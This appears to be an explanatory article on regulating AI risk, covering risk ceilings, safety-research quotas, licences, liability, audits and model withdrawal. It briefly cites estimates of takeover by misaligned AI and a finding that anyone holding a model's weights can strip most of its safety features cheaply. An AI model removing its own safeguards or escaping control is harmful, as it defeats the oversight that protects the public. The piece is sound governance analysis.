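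If research is less productive than estimated, a ceiling fails differently from a fixed schedule, because it delays the developer. A developer that must obey the ceiling finishes 25 months late if research is half as productive as estimated, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive. By then the rival may have overtaken it.

If a rule fixes how the developer divides its computing power, development keeps to the schedule, but the danger depends on how well the safety research works. Gan tests a rule that allows 7.7 percent of computing power for capability research and requires 25 percent for safety, which delays the final model by 12 months. If the safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of a catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer operating each dangerous model that comes before the final one.

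The plan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models still applies to later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than Gan estimates. Critics and defenders of today's safety research disagree about whether such knowledge carries over, and an answer would help them and the regulator.

Gan does not model the rival's choices and assumes that the developer obeys the rule. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the final AI model is complete, perhaps because an AI still under control can help align its successors.

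### Who would estimate the risk?

A risk ceiling needs an estimate of the risk, and AI regulators have nothing like aviation's collision data. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, while surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures and the AI Futures Project's 75 percent cover different periods and events, but they show how far apart two assessors of the same model might be.

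An assessor who thinks a model is a third as dangerous as it is will let a developer take three times the permitted risk. If developers can choose their assessors, they will probably prefer the optimistic ones, and a rule meant to prevent a false sense of security would then be based on underestimates of the risk.

Limits on capability or computing power are easier to check than quotas for safety research. According to Gan, regulators can detect large amounts of computing power and tell whether a company is using it to train models or to serve customers. Safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research, so a company could meet a safety quota by relabelling some of its ordinary work. But a limit on computing power becomes looser over time, because better methods let companies build more capable models with the same chips.

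A regulator could start with a limit on computing power or on particular uses, and relax it only on strong evidence that a safeguard works. This does not require an exact risk estimate, but it delays useful systems that were safe all along. The delay does the most harm where AI is already saving lives. A single limit on computing power would also apply to both a medical system and a hacking system.

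### Licences and liability

A licence would let a government block a release that benefits the developer but harms society. Guest and colleagues think a government's interests are likely to be closer to the public's than the developer's are, partly because the government gains less from the release. In the dangerous-valley example, a regulator that cared about society as a whole would refuse a system with a 20 percent chance of disaster and allow one with a 1 percent chance.

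But regulators can relax too. Guest and colleagues point out that the dangerous valley can affect anyone with influence over a release, including regulators and the public. A minister who wants the tax revenue or a military advantage might approve the system at 20 percent risk. An overcautious regulator would refuse at 1 percent risk, even though society would gain from the release.

Licences for training powerful models, or for owning very large computing clusters, would also reduce the number of companies that could make a reckless release. Strong security would help too, by making finished models harder to steal. But a few companies and governments would then control a powerful technology.

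Liability makes the developer pay for more of the harm. In the valley example, the developer stood to gain 10 and lose 20. If the law raised its loss to 60, it would release only once the risk fell below about 17 percent. That would prevent the release at 20 percent but not one at 15 percent, which would still have an expected payoff of −135 for society. Full protection would require a far larger loss, which many companies couldn't pay.

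Even a developer that pays for all the harm it causes may take more risk after a safety advance, as in the single-developer model. Liability removes the moral hazard, so the developer takes the extra risk only if it expects to gain more than it would have to pay its victims. But liability also keeps some useful products from appearing, because the developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit.

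A government could also reduce the reward for taking risks. Guest and colleagues suggest a "windfall clause", under which AI developers would give away part of any profits above a very high level. If the developer in the example kept only 3 of its 10, with its loss still at 20, it would release the system only when the risk was below 15 percent. This can work even when the company couldn't pay for a disaster, because the money comes from its profits. But it would also make investors less willing to fund very profitable uses of AI that carry little danger.

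### Audits and plain statements

Independent auditors can correct a developer that overrates its safeguards. The overconfident company that sold its model to five groups of customers ran a total risk of 34 percent. An auditor who found the real risk could have limited the company to one group and a total risk of 8 percent. Guest and colleagues expect auditors to be more objective than developers because auditors have less incentive to find a system safe to deploy. This advantage shrinks if the developer picks the auditor and can hire a different one next time.

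An accurate audit can reassure a cautious company enough that it sells its model more widely, but combining audits with a ceiling would limit this response. Audits also take time and require companies to show outsiders their most sensitive systems, which creates another way for secrets to leak.

An easier measure is for researchers to state plainly which dangers a method covers and whether they expect it to work on more capable models. Guest and colleagues recommend that funders require this, and that governments pay outside experts to check developers' claims and publish what they find. The experts should also praise good work, to give companies a reason to do it.

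A statement of a misuse filter's limits might read: "This filter blocks most requests about known viruses. We have not tested it on other pathogens, or on any model stronger than this one." A manager who reads that is less likely to treat the filter as permission to release the next model. Attackers can also use the statement to look for gaps in the filter, so a company might give the details only to its regulator and publish a shorter version. Researchers can't list gaps they don't know about, and a manager who wants to release the model can ignore the statement.

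### Withdrawing a model

Even with good audits, some releases will turn out to be mistakes. Guest and colleagues recommend that developers keep models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet, so they can restrict or withdraw a model later. A developer that publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can't get them back. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that anyone with the weights of a language model could remove most of its safety features for a few hundred dollars.

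Suppose the company's 34 percent risk of an incident is spread evenly over a year. If the company discovers its mistake after a month and withdraws the model, the chance of an incident is only about 3.4 percent. Withdrawal can't prevent a disaster that happens before anyone notices the problem. Withdrawing a model is also hard when hospitals or power stations depend on it, so customers would need a backup, which costs money even if they never use it. To be able to withdraw the model, the company must also keep the weights private, which prevents outside researchers from studying it freely.

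Being able to withdraw a model is itself a safety advance, but it may lead companies to release models they would otherwise have held back. If a company released ten such models, all equally dangerous, and withdrew each after a month, the total chance of an incident would be about 29 percent, almost as high as if it had left one of them on sale for a year. A regulator could prevent this by approving each release only if it would be acceptable even if the model could not be withdrawn.
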